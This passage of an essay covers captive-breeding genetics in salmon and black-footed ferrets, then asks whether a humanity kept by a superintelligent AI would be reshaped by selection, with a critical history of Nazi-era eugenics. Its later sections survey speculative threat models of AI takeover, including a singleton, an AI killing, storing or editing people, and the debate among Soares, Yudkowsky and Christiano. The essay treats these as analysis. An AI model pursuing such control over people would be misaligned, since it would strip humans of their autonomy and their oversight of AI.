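pNOB is the proportion of the broodstock that was born in the wild, and pHOS is the proportion of the fish spawning in the river that was born in the hatchery. If 60% of the broodstock is wild-born and 30% of the river's spawners are hatchery-born, PNI is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67. That is the minimum that the Hatchery Scientific Review Group, a panel that advises hatcheries in the Pacific Northwest, recommends for the populations of greatest conservation importance.

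If the two proportions stay constant, PNI is the long-run fraction of generations that a gene spends in the wild, which Lynch and O'Hely call ω. A value above 0.5 means that genes spend more generations under selection in the river than in the hatchery.

The rule comes from a model that the fisheries biologist Michael Ford published in 2002 in *Selection in captivity during supportive breeding may reduce fitness in the wild*. In the model, a single trait has one optimum in captivity and another in the wild. In each generation, selection moves the average for hatchery-born fish towards the captive optimum and the average for river-born fish towards the wild one. The exchange of breeders then brings the two averages closer together. Both settle somewhere between the optima.

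The table gives an idea of the result, using the fitness curves described earlier, which peak at 18 cm in the river and 22 cm in the hatchery. It assumes that heritability is 0.3, that length has a standard deviation of 1 cm, and that 30% of the river's spawners always come from the hatchery.

| Wild-born share of broodstock | PNI | Final average length in the river | Loss of fitness in the river |
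|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 21.5 cm | 71% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 19.8 cm | 27% |
| 60% | 0.67 | 18.5 cm | 3% |
| 100% | 0.77 | 18.3 cm | 1% |

Even a modest share of wild broodstock helps a great deal. A closed hatchery stock can do harm at much lower rates of straying. If just 5% of the river's spawners came from one, the river fish would still end up 1.9 cm too long and lose 30% of their fitness. Ford likewise found that a little gene flow from a closed stock could shift a wild population most of the way to the captive optimum. Williams and Hoffman summarise the model as showing that wild broodstock reduces the loss without eliminating it.

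A PNI of 0.67 is less reassuring than the table suggests. With these values, the average length of a hatchery stock would move by less than a millimetre in its first generation, too little to produce the 15% deficit that biologists found in first-generation Hood River steelhead. Selection in real hatcheries may be much stronger, or act on many traits at once. The model also ignores harmful mutations. In Lynch and O'Hely's model, a PNI of 0.67 eventually causes a 39% loss if captivity removes all selection and each fish has one new harmful mutation.

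The rule also requires plenty of wild fish. A hatchery on a river with 50 wild salmon can meet its broodstock target only by removing fish that would otherwise have spawned naturally. A stock can also change even when all its parents are wild. Williams and Hoffman cite a Chinook programme that bred only from wild-born fish, where body size and the timing of maturation still changed, although the researchers could not tell whether the causes were genetic.

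### Frozen cells and cloned ferrets

Frozen genomes do not evolve. Sperm from a wild-caught male is genetically the same after 50 years in a freezer, even if his living descendants have adapted to captivity. If keepers use it to father young, each offspring gets half its genes directly from the wild-caught male.

Sperm is the easiest material to store. Williams and Hoffman surveyed work on 241 species and found mostly frozen sperm, some frozen embryos, and frozen eggs in only two species. Small structural changes can ruin an egg. Each species needs its own freezing method, and a female of the same species or a domestic relative must carry the young. Frozen cells from skin or other tissue avoid the problem of freezing eggs, but turning them into an animal requires cloning.

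The North American black-footed ferret is the main test of this. By early 1987, 18 were left, all in captivity, according to ECOticias' *Un perro de rancho llevó a casa un hurón de patas negras* (2026). Only seven of them founded the breeding population. A wild-caught female called Willa died in 1988 without descendants, but the San Diego Zoo kept her cells frozen. *Black-Footed Ferret Genetic Rescue*, by the conservation group Revive & Restore, reports that Willa's genome had nearly three times as much genetic diversity as the living population.

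The first clone, Elizabeth Ann, was born in December 2020 but developed a disease of the womb and never bred. Two more clones, Antonia and Noreen, were born in May 2023, and Antonia raised two kits in 2024. At the time, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) had no plans to release them.

The latest breeding results are from summer 2025, when Antonia, Noreen and Antonia's offspring produced four litters totaling 12 kits, the agency announced in *A New Generation Begins*. By then, Elizabeth Ann and Noreen had died. Revive & Restore's *Five Years Later* counts 15 ferrets with Willa's genes in the breeding population, which makes Willa its eighth founder. ECOticias still gave the same count in November 2026.

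The project shows that a lost founder's genes can be brought back after more than 30 years. Its purpose was to restore diversity, though, and nobody has tested whether it also reverses adaptation to captivity. It might, because Willa's genes were not exposed to nearly four decades of selection in breeding centres. Releasing kits with and without Willa's ancestry at the same sites would test this directly, but 15 animals are too few.

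People are also storing cells much faster than anyone can use them. *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup* (Phelan, 2026) describes a plan by the US government and the company Colossal to store genetic material from the country's 2,300 protected species. Freezing cells preserves none of what animals learn from their parents, and frozen genomes do not adapt to new diseases or a warmer climate.

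### Whether the wild can undo the change

If captivity can change a population in a few generations, selection in the wild might reverse the change. To test the first step, Araki, Cooper and Blouin used the Hood River pedigrees to follow steelhead that had hatched in the river but had one or two hatchery-born parents (*Carry-over effect of captive breeding*, 2009). Fish with two hatchery-born parents had 37% of the reproductive success of fish with two wild-born parents, and fish with one had 87%.

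These steelhead had never lived in a hatchery, though non-genetic effects passed on by their parents may explain some of the deficit. If only additive variants had caused it, fish with one hatchery-born parent should have had a relative fitness of about 69%. The higher figure would fit partly recessive variants, as in Frankham's account, but the estimates varied from year to year and may be too imprecise to distinguish the two explanations. Either way, a generation of selection in the river had not eliminated the deficit. The researchers calculated that the whole population's fitness would have been 8% higher without this carry-over.

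Given time, natural selection removes captive genes from a wild population. In 2021, Wacker and colleagues reported on a river in northern Norway where escaped farmed salmon had been breeding with wild ones for about four generations. They followed two year-classes of young fish to the age of two. Fish with farmed ancestry survived 70% less often than wild fish in one year-class and 49% less often in the other. The farmed share of ancestry among the young fish fell by 64% and 37% respectively.

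At those rates, a river could lose most of its farmed ancestry within a few generations if the escapes stopped. The decline would probably slow later, because interbreeding scatters the remaining farmed variants among otherwise wild fish, where each variant does too little harm for selection to remove it quickly. Selection removes farmed ancestry through the deaths of fish that carry it, and as long as farmed salmon keep escaping, those deaths will continue without ever removing it all.

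European rabbits have readapted to the wild over a longer period. People released rabbits of full or partial domestic descent in many parts of the world, and some of these populations became enormous. Andrade and colleagues sequenced 297 rabbits from three continents for *Selection against domestication alleles in introduced rabbit populations* (2024). Variants that had become common during domestication had tended to become rarer again in the wild. Some of the clearest signs of selection were near genes involved in the brain and nervous system. But the introduced rabbits had mixed wild and domestic ancestry, so they already carried wild variants that selection could favour.

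Readaptation needs heritable variation in the traits that matter in the wild. A stock that has lost every gene variant that helps it hide from herons can regain one only by mutation or by crossing with other animals. Even with enough variation, a population may not fully readapt. In 2000, Teotónio and Rose returned 25 laboratory populations of fruit flies to their ancestral conditions for 50 generations. Some traits returned fully to their ancestral state and others did not, and crossing populations to increase their variation made no difference.

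Reversing the change also takes enough survivors to keep the population going while it adapts. Suppose keepers release 1,000 hatchery fish that average 22 cm into the river where fitness peaks at 18 cm. Suppose also that a pair in a perfectly suited population would raise four young to adulthood. With the values used for the table, selection closes 6% of the gap in each generation. The population shrinks to about 400 fish in the first generation and to around 45 by the seventh, then starts to grow. If the keepers had released 100 fish, the same decline would leave only four or five, and the population would very likely die out.

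Keepers can improve those odds by releasing animals over several years, or by choosing animals whose traits are closest to the optimum in the wild. Where that optimum shifts unpredictably from year to year, Sauve and colleagues suggest releasing a variety of types so that at least some suit the conditions they meet.

None of this works without a wild habitat where the animals can live. In 2016, Wyoming returned captive-bred black-footed ferrets to Meeteetse, where the last wild population had lived. Plague, which kills both ferrets and prairie dogs, struck in 2018 and 2023, and 18 more ferrets were released between the two outbreaks. Biologists searched the area for a couple of hundred hours in August 2026 and found no ferrets (Koshmrl 2026, *No black-footed ferrets found in Meeteetse*).

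## Whether a humanity kept by a superintelligence would be reshaped

Suppose that a superintelligence, an AI far better than any person at almost every kind of thinking, controls the world and keeps a human population alive. This would be a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. The keeper might run every detail of people's lives or do little more than supply food and prevent wars, and it need not intend to change anyone.

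The argument that such a population would change as captive animals do has four premises:

1. People go on having children for many generations.
2. The keeper's arrangements affect who has children, and how many.
3. The traits that make the difference are partly heritable.
4. Nothing offsets the effect.

If all four are true, the population comes to fit the arrangements. In terms of the breeder's equation, S and h² are both above zero, so each generation adds another response. The arrangements also have to stay similar for long enough that these responses add up instead of cancelling out. The conclusion does not establish which traits would change or how fast, and it would hold even if the shift were too small to notice in 10,000 years.

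### Whether people would go on having children

A keeper that cured ageing and capped the population could allow new children only as people died. With one death a year for every 10,000 people, about 90% of the original population would still be alive after 1,000 years, and selection among the tenth born since then could hardly move the average. Long lives alone wouldn't slow the change. If the population could grow and people still had children at about 30, new generations would arrive as quickly as they do now, and the original people would soon be a small minority.

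A keeper might also store people instead of letting them live. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the AI researcher Nate Soares accepts that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Stored minds and frozen embryos do not evolve, just as the cells of Willa the ferret did not evolve in storage.

Digital people could change much faster than biological ones. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that they could copy themselves almost instantly and the copies would not need to grow up. If one person's copies double in number every seven days and another's every eight, after 168 days the first will have about 17 million copies and the second about 2 million. Computing power would soon run out, so the keeper would have to ration copying, and its rationing rule would determine which minds multiplied.

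Selection among copied people would not depend on genes. A copy would inherit all of its original's traits, including memories and habits, so learned tameness would spread in the same way as inherited tameness.

Whether people go on having children therefore depends on what the keeper wants to preserve. The animal evidence is most relevant if the keeper wants people to live and reproduce roughly as they do now.

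### Selection through birth rates today

Modern populations provide direct evidence that social conditions affect which gene variants spread. Researchers measure this with polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many DNA variants. The scores avoid one weakness of the breeder's equation, which is that a trait can be associated with larger families without changing in the next generation. A variant, however, becomes rarer if its carriers have fewer children for any reason.

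Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated a genetic score for years of schooling in 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. For each standard deviation increase in the score, women had 0.084 fewer children, against an average of 2.84, and men had 0.054 fewer, against an average of 2.73. People with high scores also had their first child later.

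From these differences, the researchers calculated that the average score was falling by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. The score captures only 3.74% of the variation in schooling. If all the relevant variants account for 30%, and the unmeasured ones affect births in the same way, the full genetic component is falling by about 0.028 standard deviations per decade. A less predictive version of the score fell more slowly, by almost exactly the ratio this method predicts, which makes the extrapolation more credible.

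Schooling explains only part of the link between score and number of children. Among women with the same amount of education, those with higher scores still had fewer children. The parents' age mattered more, since the link disappeared when the researchers left out children born to mothers of 21 or younger and fathers of 22 or younger. Selection against the score in Iceland therefore depended on very early parenthood, which customs and contraception can change within a generation.

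The environment has also affected these traits far more than genetic change has. Kong and colleagues estimate that the full genetic decline would lower IQ by 0.3 points per decade if nothing else changed, but a meta-analysis they cite found that IQ scores rose by 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978.

British data show a similar pattern across many traits. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) used UK Biobank, a health study of volunteers, to compare 33 polygenic scores with the number of children people had. After they corrected for who volunteers, 23 of the scores had a statistically significant link with family size. In general, people whose scores predicted higher earnings, more education and better health had fewer children. Several average scores changed by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births,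 although emigration or differences in who volunteered could explain part of the change.

The links were strongest among people with low incomes, little education or no partner living with them, and they reversed among mothers who had their first child later. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with an economic theory. Higher wages make children more affordable, but they also mean that parents lose more income when they take time away from work. For people on low incomes, the second effect is stronger. If that is right, a keeper that provided for everyone and left no paid work would remove much of the cause, and we could infer little from today's trends about who would have more children under its care.

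The direction of selection has changed before. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, a 2025 review, cites a study of English wills in which the richest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. With industrialisation, people with higher incomes generally came to have smaller families. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* reports a long-term rise in the genetic predictor of schooling, which has recently fallen in Iceland. Schools did not exist for most of that period, so the variants must have spread because of some other effect, which the researchers could not identify.

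A powerful authority can influence births without any genetic aim, as the state did in Soviet Estonia. It controlled most housing, and young people had a much better chance of getting a flat if they were married with a child. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) lists this among the reasons that Estonian fertility rose in the late 1960s, against the trend in the rest of Europe. Such a policy causes selection only if people with certain heritable traits respond to it more than others do.

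Meitern and Hõrak used the population register to compare education with family size for Estonians born between 1925 and 1977. Women with only primary education had the most children throughout. Among men born since the 1950s, the more educated had more children, although the register misses some fathers, which may exaggerate the difference. Parents pass most genetic variants to sons and daughters alike, so opposite selection in the two sexes partly cancels out.

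The study also shows that culture can easily override selection. In every educational group, women who had their first child earlier had more children. But among women with university-level education, the average age at first birth rose from 24.4 for those born in 1966 to 27.4 for those born in 1977. If age at first birth had a heritability of 0.3 and a standard deviation of five years, selection on these women would have lowered the average age by only about 0.2 years per generation.

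Selection on people is therefore weak, and its direction depends on social conditions. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, a 2026 paper, cites an estimate that genetic differences account for only about 15% of the variation in fertility. It also argues that widespread birth control has reduced the opportunity for selection, because family sizes now differ less.

### How far a trait could move

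To see what weak selection could do over time, suppose that the keeper asks people to apply before they have a child and approves every application. Most people apply without a second thought, but the 4.5% who most resent supervision refuse and remain childless. If resentment follows a bell curve, S is about 0.1 standard deviations towards acceptance. With a heritability of 0.3, close to the figure for fearfulness in foxes, the response is:

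R = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 standard deviations per generation

At that rate, the average moves by one standard deviation in about 33 generations, or 1,000 years at 30 years per generation. The average person would then be more accepting of supervision than 84% of the original population. The selection differential would be the same if everyone had children but people had 10% more children for each standard deviation of acceptance. The table shows how the time depends on that percentage and on parents' age when they have children.

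| Extra children per standard deviation of the trait | Response per generation | Time to move one standard deviation, 30-year generations | Time to move one standard deviation, 300-year generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003 | 10,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 10% | 0.03 | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| 50% | 0.15 | 200 years | 2,000 years |

Real selection on people can be about as strong as in the middle row. Kong and colleagues' figure for the full genetic component of schooling equals about 0.05 standard deviations of schooling per 30-year generation. But this figure depends on their extrapolation, and the same selection would have to continue for centuries.

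King's rats became docile and much more fertile within 25 generations, and 25 human generations would take 750 years. Expecting people to change in that time assumes that selection caused all of the change in the rats and would be equally strong in people. But rats have large litters, so a few fertile females could produce much of the next generation. Selection would have far less room to act if people had about two children each.

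Neither 750 nor 1,000 years is a forecast. The calculation for people assumes that a superintelligence keeps the same application system for a millennium and that nobody responds to its effects. It also assumes that willingness to apply is a single stable trait with constant heritability. Children who grew up with the system might all find it normal, in which case hardly anyone would refuse and S would fall to almost zero. The figures are useful mainly for showing that unplanned selection on people would take centuries even if it were fairly strong and steady.

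Genetic drift would also move the average, and its effect would be larger in a smaller population. In a "terrarium" with an effective population size of 50, drift would typically move the average by about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction over 33 generations, enough to obscure part of the response to selection. With an effective size of 500, the typical shift would be only about 0.14 standard deviations.

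People might also change in ways that have little to do with being kept. Bostrom observes that modern people do not try to have as many children as possible. He expects that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would evolve a stronger desire for children or an aversion to birth control. A keeper that fed every child and set no limit on family size would allow this evolution to continue, while a strict limit would largely stop it. The most likely change in a generously kept population might therefore be a stronger desire for children rather than docility.

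### Whether a keeper would hold the genes steady

A superintelligence could probably counteract changes this slow. It could read everyone's genome, see which variants were spreading, and encourage people who carried the alternatives to have more children. Bostrom suggests using taxes and subsidies to change which traits lead to reproductive success. It could also use sperm and eggs stored at the beginning to produce children, as zoos hope to do with frozen cells.

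The keeper could offset the shift of 0.03 standard deviations in the application example by choosing among embryos. With a heritability of 0.3 and perfect knowledge of the relevant variants, picking the better of two embryos would change the child's expected trait value by about 0.22 standard deviations, so the keeper would need to do this for only one birth in seven. If the keeper's genetic score captured only a tenth of the genetic variation, the keeper would need to choose for nearly half of all births. Offsetting changes in hundreds of traits at once would be harder, because the best embryo for one trait may be worse for another.

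People can already do a crude version of this. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, IVF patients can have embryos screened for complex diseases and for traits such as height and educational attainment, although this is not standard care. The differences between one couple's embryos are often modest. In *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, the embryo chosen by breast cancer score typically ranked only 10 to 12 points away from the one standard quality grading would have selected. A superintelligence would presumably have better scores, but it would still be limited to the variants the parents carried unless it also edited genes.

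It is harder to say why a superintelligence would want to keep gene frequencies steady. A keeper that valued humanity as a specimen might want people to stay as it found them. One that cared about people's wishes might ask them, and they might prefer to remove the variants that cause serious diseases. A keeper that found calm people easier to manage would have a reason to let the genetic change continue. One that wanted people only to survive might ignore their genes, and then nothing would stop the selection or the build-up of harmful mutations.

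A superintelligence committed to keeping humanity stable would still have to choose which population to preserve, because human gene frequencies were already changing before it took control. It might restore the frequencies from its first year in control or let existing trends continue. Even if it held every frequency steady, upbringing and culture would still change how people behaved.

Bostrom considers an extreme case, in which embryo scanning removes every unwanted mutation and cloning prevents parents' genes from recombining. He argues that even this might not stop new kinds of people from appearing, since learning and social change also shape character. Preventing that might require a completely static society, which he thinks is undesirable in itself.

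Bostrom fears that free competition could eventually eliminate minds that enjoy art, friendship and play if minds that do nothing but work reproduce faster. He thinks only a singleton could prevent this, because any smaller power that protected leisure would lose out to rivals that did not. A single keeper could therefore shield people from some evolutionary pressures as well as create new ones. Its effect would depend on its aims, so the premise that nothing would offset the change is the weakest of the four.

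### Unplanned selection, breeding and editing

A keeper could change a population by accident, by choosing who has children, or by altering genomes or minds directly. The argument from captive animals applies mainly to accidental change, since it doesn't assume that the keeper wants a different kind of human.

Rainey, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes how this could happen with an AI system that lasts indefinitely and never reproduces. If such a system controls how people communicate, make decisions and receive resources, it also affects which people leave descendants. As a borderline case, Rainey imagines institutions that let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system. People who could not work with the system would have no children, like the otters at Trut's institute that never bred in captivity.

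The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks thinks even everyday AI might have effects of this kind. In *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, a 2024 article that Live Science republished from The Conversation, he compares these effects to the origin of dogs. People drove off or killed the most reactive wolves that came near them, which unintentionally made the remaining wolves less fearful and aggressive. Brooks speculates that if people rely more on AI to remember things, human brains might evolve to be smaller, which would make births safer. AI companions might favour people who feel less lonely without human company, and apps that stoke anger might favour those who can ignore them.

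Each of these suggestions also requires that people with the trait leave more children, since otherwise it would not spread. Relying on a phone to remember things does not lead small-brained people to have more children, and caesarean sections have already made large heads less dangerous at birth. The idea about companions is more plausible, since someone content with an AI partner might well have fewer children. But selection would then favour people who dislike such partners rather than solitary people.

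Brooks stresses that he is speculating and might well be wrong. He considers genetic change a more distant concern than AI's effects on people now alive, though he thinks it could eventually affect valued traits such as friendship, trust and intelligence. Culture would almost certainly change first, because habits can spread through a population in a decade, while gene frequencies change only as people are born and die.

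Deliberate breeding could change people much faster than accidental selection. People who compare humanity's future to dog breeding imagine a superintelligence choosing parents for obedience, for skill at particular jobs, or for small bodies that need less food. If it selected as strictly as the Russian fox team did, it could produce very large changes in temperament within a few centuries.

But a superintelligence would rarely have a good reason to breed people in this way. Dog breeders worked through generations of puppies because they had no quicker method. Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would not keep trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. An AI that wanted obedient workers could build machines instead of waiting 30 years for each generation of humans. Slow breeding makes sense only if the AI wants biological humans in particular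 and cannot, or will not, edit them.

Editing could change humanity without generations of selection. If the keeper edited embryos, it could change everyone born in a single year. If it could alter adult brains, it would not need to wait for births. We can't estimate how likely this is from hatcheries and fur farms, because the result would depend on what the keeper wanted rather than on which people happened to have more children.

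### What a keeper might want to change

Soares and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discuss that question on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they respond to the hope that AIs will protect people as conservationists protect wildlife. They mainly expect that an AI would have strange desires and would not keep people at all. But they argue that even an AI with a humanlike drive to preserve nature would probably change the people it preserved.

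Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument with how humans conserve other species. People make great efforts to save pandas but let less appealing species die out, and many would be glad to eliminate mosquitoes that carry malaria. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way out. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people with good enough technology might alter the flies to numb their victims or lay their eggs in plants. The wish to preserve nature is mixed with all our other values, such as a dislike of suffering.

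They expect any such wish in an AI to be mixed with its other preferences too, which might be very unlike ours. An AI might find some ordinary human states of mind as repellent as we find screwworms, and create people without music or loneliness. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds a slower version in which the AI lets humanity grow and change but nudges each change towards its own tastes. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

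Yudkowsky and Soares are right that wanting to preserve people does not imply wanting to leave them unchanged. But the way humans conserve animals doesn't clearly support their view. Zoos work hard to keep animals as they were in the wild, even preserving the fear that makes many of them difficult to handle. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that zoos lack the technology to do much else, and that people who could easily remove an animal's suffering might choose to. Since nobody has had that choice on a large scale, current practice can't show what a conservationist with unlimited power would do.

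Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, disputes the claim that an AI would care too little to keep people alive. In a comment on Soares's post, he estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he notes that people would spend far more than that on many goals, including the environment and the wishes of gods they do not believe in. An AI might therefore spare people even if it cared about them only very slightly.

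An AI that spared people might still edit them, a possibility Christiano addresses in his comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another of Soares's 2023 posts. He argues that people like having cows around, which better-designed cow-shaped objects might satisfy, but also care slightly about what the actual cows want. People also value the autonomy of those they try to help, and usually try something else if the person hates the kind of help offered. An AI with even a little of this attitude would have a reason not to edit people who objected.

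Soares replies that such a concern would have to take just the right form. If he had five dollars to spend on fish, he would help them grow into creatures that understood friendship, if he could, rather than simply satisfy their wishes. He thinks an AI that cared slightly about something like humans might likewise produce a "facsimile" of humanity, and he counts that as killing us. He also worries that an AI that granted wishes could lead people to ruin their own lives by giving them great power before they were wise enough to use it.

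Another participant answers that an AI afraid of harming people could leave them alone. Oliver Habryka doubts that concern for existing people would survive long reflection. He expects that after enough thought, even he would see no reason to favour existing minds over better ones that could exist. Christiano replies that this is a prediction about what people would value after reflection, and he does not expect them to abandon nearly all their concern for existing creatures.

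Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI would care about particular people and what they want, or about the world containing something like people. Only the first kind of concern gives people a say in whether they change. It is hard to tell from human behaviour alone which is more likely, because people show both. They respect a friend's odd habits, but they also breed dogs whose faces are too flat for them to breathe easily, because they like the look.

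Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and he accepts that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. His argument makes unwanted editing less certain, but it gives no reason to expect that unplanned selection would stop. A keeper that respected people's choices and otherwise left them alone would let differences in family size continue, along with the slow genetic changes they cause. To prevent these changes without overriding anyone's choices, it would have to tell people what was happening and let them decide whether to act.

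### Where the comparison with animals fails

Unlike hatchery fish, people can understand what is happening to them. If they learned that the application system was making their descendants more compliant, they could demand a different system, or those who resented it could decide to apply after all. Some might have large families in protest. Any of these responses would change S, and the breeder's equation does not account for people changing their behavior in response to its predictions.

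Objecting would help only if the keeper cared or people had some power over it. A commenter on Soares's first post argues that an advanced AI society could assign several superintelligent police to each human. Rebellion against such a force would be hopeless. Protest could still influence a keeper that had the slight concern for what people want that Christiano describes.

People also choose their own partners, whereas salmon in hatcheries and houbara in breeding centres are no longer selected for their ability to court or compete for mates. If a keeper let people go on choosing, this kind of selection would continue. If it matched couples itself, or if AI companions replaced many human relationships, human mating would become more like mating in a breeding centre.

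The reasons for childlessness differ too. Fear stops many wild-caught animals from breeding, but people with birth control mostly decide whether to have children, so their beliefs and hopes matter as much as their stress hormones. Someone might be calm under a superintelligence and still see no point in having a child. Parents also teach their children attitudes, so acceptance of the keeper could spread through families with no genetic change.

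Finally, if the keeper controlled everyone, researchers would have no wild humans to compare with kept ones. Biologists learned almost everything they know about how hatcheries affect steelhead by comparing hatchery fish with wild ones in the same river. Without a wild population, no common-garden experiment could separate the effects of the keeper's arrangements from other changes over the same centuries. Researchers could compare later genomes with DNA stored in today's biobanks. This would reveal which variants had become more common, but not how their carriers would have lived without a keeper.

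The lack of a wild population would also make the change harder to reverse. Salmon managers can bring wild fish into a hatchery's broodstock, but a kept humanity would have only stored cells, gene editing and whatever variation it still carried. It would also be harder to test how well kept people could manage on their own, because they have no obvious equivalent of the river into which hatchery salmon are released. People already depend on farms, medicine and power grids, so anyone designing such a test would first have to decide which of these to leave in place.

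## Whether such a change would be a loss

When biologists say that captivity harmed the Hood River steelhead, they mean that hatchery fish leave fewer offspring in the river. This measure of loss applies to the steelhead because the river still exists, managers want fish to spawn in it, and researchers can count the young. It would not apply to a humanity that lived entirely within its keeper's arrangements, because there would be no outside environment in which to measure reproduction.

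People have lived as hunters, farmers and office workers, and none of these ways of life is the natural one against which to judge the others. The world of 2026 could be used as the standard, but kept people would never have to raise children in it. Adaptation would raise their fitness in the environment where they did live.

Even for salmon, counting offspring does not show that a change is a loss. If a stock leaves fewer offspring in the river but more in the hatchery, a manager who wants wild runs sees damage, but a fish farmer might see an improvement. Biologists rarely have to defend the preference for wild salmon because most of their readers share it. Anyone who says that a preserved humanity has lost something has to name what it has lost and explain why that matters.

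### Domestication and Nazi race policy

In the early twentieth century, several influential scientists presented such judgements as biological findings. Darwin had been more cautious. *On human self-domestication, psychiatry, and eugenics* (Brüne, 2007) quotes his remark that human breeding "has never long been controlled". Later writers no longer required deliberate selection and treated civilisation itself as domestication.

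The German anthropologist Eugen Fischer argued in 1914 that domestication had produced the differences between human races. Amidon writes in *Fischer, (Leopold Franz) Eugen* that Fischer believed Europeans had domesticated themselves by half-consciously favouring fair hair, eyes and skin. Brüne writes that Fischer wanted to exterminate these features, which is hard to reconcile with Amidon's account.

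Fischer mainly blamed "degeneration" on mixing between races. In 1908 he studied a community in what is now Namibia whose ancestors were Boer men and local women. Martinelli writes in *Wir lehnen ab, was fremd ist* that Fischer concluded that mixing with supposedly inferior peoples always led to cultural decline among Europeans. Amidon notes that Fischer's main claims assumed European superiority and that later scientists discredited them.

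From 1927 Fischer directed a national institute for anthropology, heredity and eugenics in Berlin. Hitler had read the textbook on "racial hygiene" that Fischer wrote with two colleagues. Martinelli reports that Fischer helped draft the 1933 law that led to the forced sterilisation of people with various illnesses. In 1937 he supplied medical opinions for the illegal sterilisation of Rhineland children whose fathers were black soldiers in the French army. His institute also trained SS doctors and, according to Amidon, obtained research data from people the regime exploited and murdered.

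In a 1940 paper, the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz argued that domestic animals develop faulty instincts for courtship, pair bonding and care of the young, because nothing in captivity removes the animals with defects. He claimed to see the same defects in people who lived in big cities. Lorenz had applied to join the Nazi Party in 1938, according to the Ethologische Gesellschaft's *Konrad Lorenz*. He later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on animal behaviour.

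Lorenz wrote that if a lack of natural selection was the cause, the state would need an even stricter "eradication" of "ethically inferior people". *Resistance leads to self-destruction*, a 2024 study of the bee researcher Karl von Frisch that translates these passages, notes that Lorenz never explained what he meant by eradication. It still concludes that his paper could help to justify forced sterilisation and support the mass murder of disabled people, Jews, Roma and Sinti. In 1942 Lorenz also took part in a "race psychology" study of 877 people in occupied Poland.

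Kalikow (2020) argues in *Konrad Lorenz on human degeneration and social decline* that Lorenz already believed in degeneration before the Nazis rose to power, and that he treated any human society as a form of captivity. Lorenz apologised for his 1940 paper when he accepted the Nobel Prize, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Konrad Lorenz*.

Von Frisch, who shared that prize, made a similar argument in a popular textbook. He complained that medicine and humanitarian feeling let people with heritable illnesses survive and have children, and he advocated forced sterilisation. Relaxed selection is real, but his policy does not follow from it.

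Measuring fitness requires a population, an environment and a count of offspring. Lorenz had no such measurement for people, and his ranking of them even contradicted fitness. He feared that the people he called inferior would outdo everyone else in cities, which would make them fitter there. Brüne reports that Lorenz wanted to select instead for decency and for the physique of the ancient Greeks. *Which Image for Lorenz?*, a letter to a psychiatric journal, quotes a passage in which he linked people's sense of beauty and ugliness to the symptoms of degeneration.

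High fitness does not make something valuable either. Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogens would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that would not make the outcome good.

The biological idea did not commit anyone to the policy either. Franz Boas thought people showed signs of domestication, and he strongly opposed the Nazis. Claiming that humanity has lost something is also different from claiming that some people are worth less than others. If humour became rare, someone could regret it without thinking humourless people inferior or wanting to stop them having children.

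### Dependence on the keeper

After many generations, people might be unable to live without the keeper. Of the possible changes, this is the most like a hatchery fish doing poorly in a river. But people already depend on farms, power grids and insulin factories, and if dependence were a loss in itself, agriculture and medicine would be losses too.

Dependence does harm when the support ends. People built the insulin factories and could build others, but a kept population might rely on a single supplier that it didn't know how to replace. The risk also adds up over the long periods that evolution takes. A keeper with a 0.1% chance of failing in any century would have about a 10% chance of failing over 10,000 years.

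If the keeper failed, lost skills would probably do more damage than changed genes. After a single generation of care, people who had never grown food would struggle to feed themselves. Survivors could relearn farming from books, though, while an inherited frailty might take dozens of generations to reverse. That is a good reason to take precautions, such as storing sperm and eggs from the first generations. But it does not show that the change would be bad in itself, because the weakness would matter only if the keeper failed.

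### The loss of traits people value

Bostrom gives a reason for calling a change a loss that does not depend on survival elsewhere. He criticises what he calls the Panglossian view that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has done so in the past. In one of his counterexamples, minds that run on computers compete for work and start to rent specialised modules, first for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for managing their own lives. More efficient competitors gradually replace the minds that insist on doing these things themselves. Eventually the world might be full of wealth and clever machinery but have no conscious beings to enjoy it.

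That would be a terrible loss whether a keeper, a market or unguided evolution caused it. The argument therefore also applies to ordinary human evolution. Bostrom accepts this because he sees no reason to defer to a "natural order". The argument is not an objection to most medicine, because curing a disease rarely removes anything people value.

Such a loss could count against parents' choices, even if each choice seems harmless. Bostrom gives the example of a million people who all want there to be minds in the distant future that enjoy art and friendship. Each knows that one person's actions will hardly affect the outcome, so they all spend their resources on other things, and such minds disappear.

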